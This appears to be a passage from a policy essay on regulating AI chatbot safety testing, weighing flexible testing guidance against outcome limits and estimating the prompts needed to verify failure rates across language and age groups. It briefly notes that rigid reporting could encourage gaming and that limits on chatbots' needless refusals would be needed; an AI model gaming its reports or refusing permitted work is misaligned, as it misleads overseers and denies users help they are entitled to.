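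Some official documents support this flexibility. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) says that uses of AI vary so much that organisations need tests customised to their own goals. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Neither document proposes legal limits on outcomes, so they support only the argument for leaving methods open.

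CDT warns that mandatory disclosures in the US may also have to contend with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make companies say things. A limit on how often a chatbot gives harmful answers might face less difficulty, because it would govern the product's behaviour, not the company's speech.

But nobody can check a limit for every group without results for every group. To show that the chatbot's failure rate was below 2% for all 80 combinations of language and age, the developer would need about 150 prompts for each, or 12,000 in total, even if the chatbot made no mistakes. The developer could choose how to present the results but would still have to produce them.

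Raman and colleagues take nearly the opposite position for general-purpose AI. In their view, the law can't prescribe fair outcomes for a model whose uses nobody has foreseen, so it should prescribe how companies gather information. The four-fifths rule, for example, makes sense for a hiring tool but not for a chatbot that helps with homework.

Their objection is less persuasive for harms that are much the same in every setting. A chatbot should not encourage a suicidal child in any product or language, so regulators could set a limit on such answers with little knowledge of the context. They would also have to set a limit on needless refusals.
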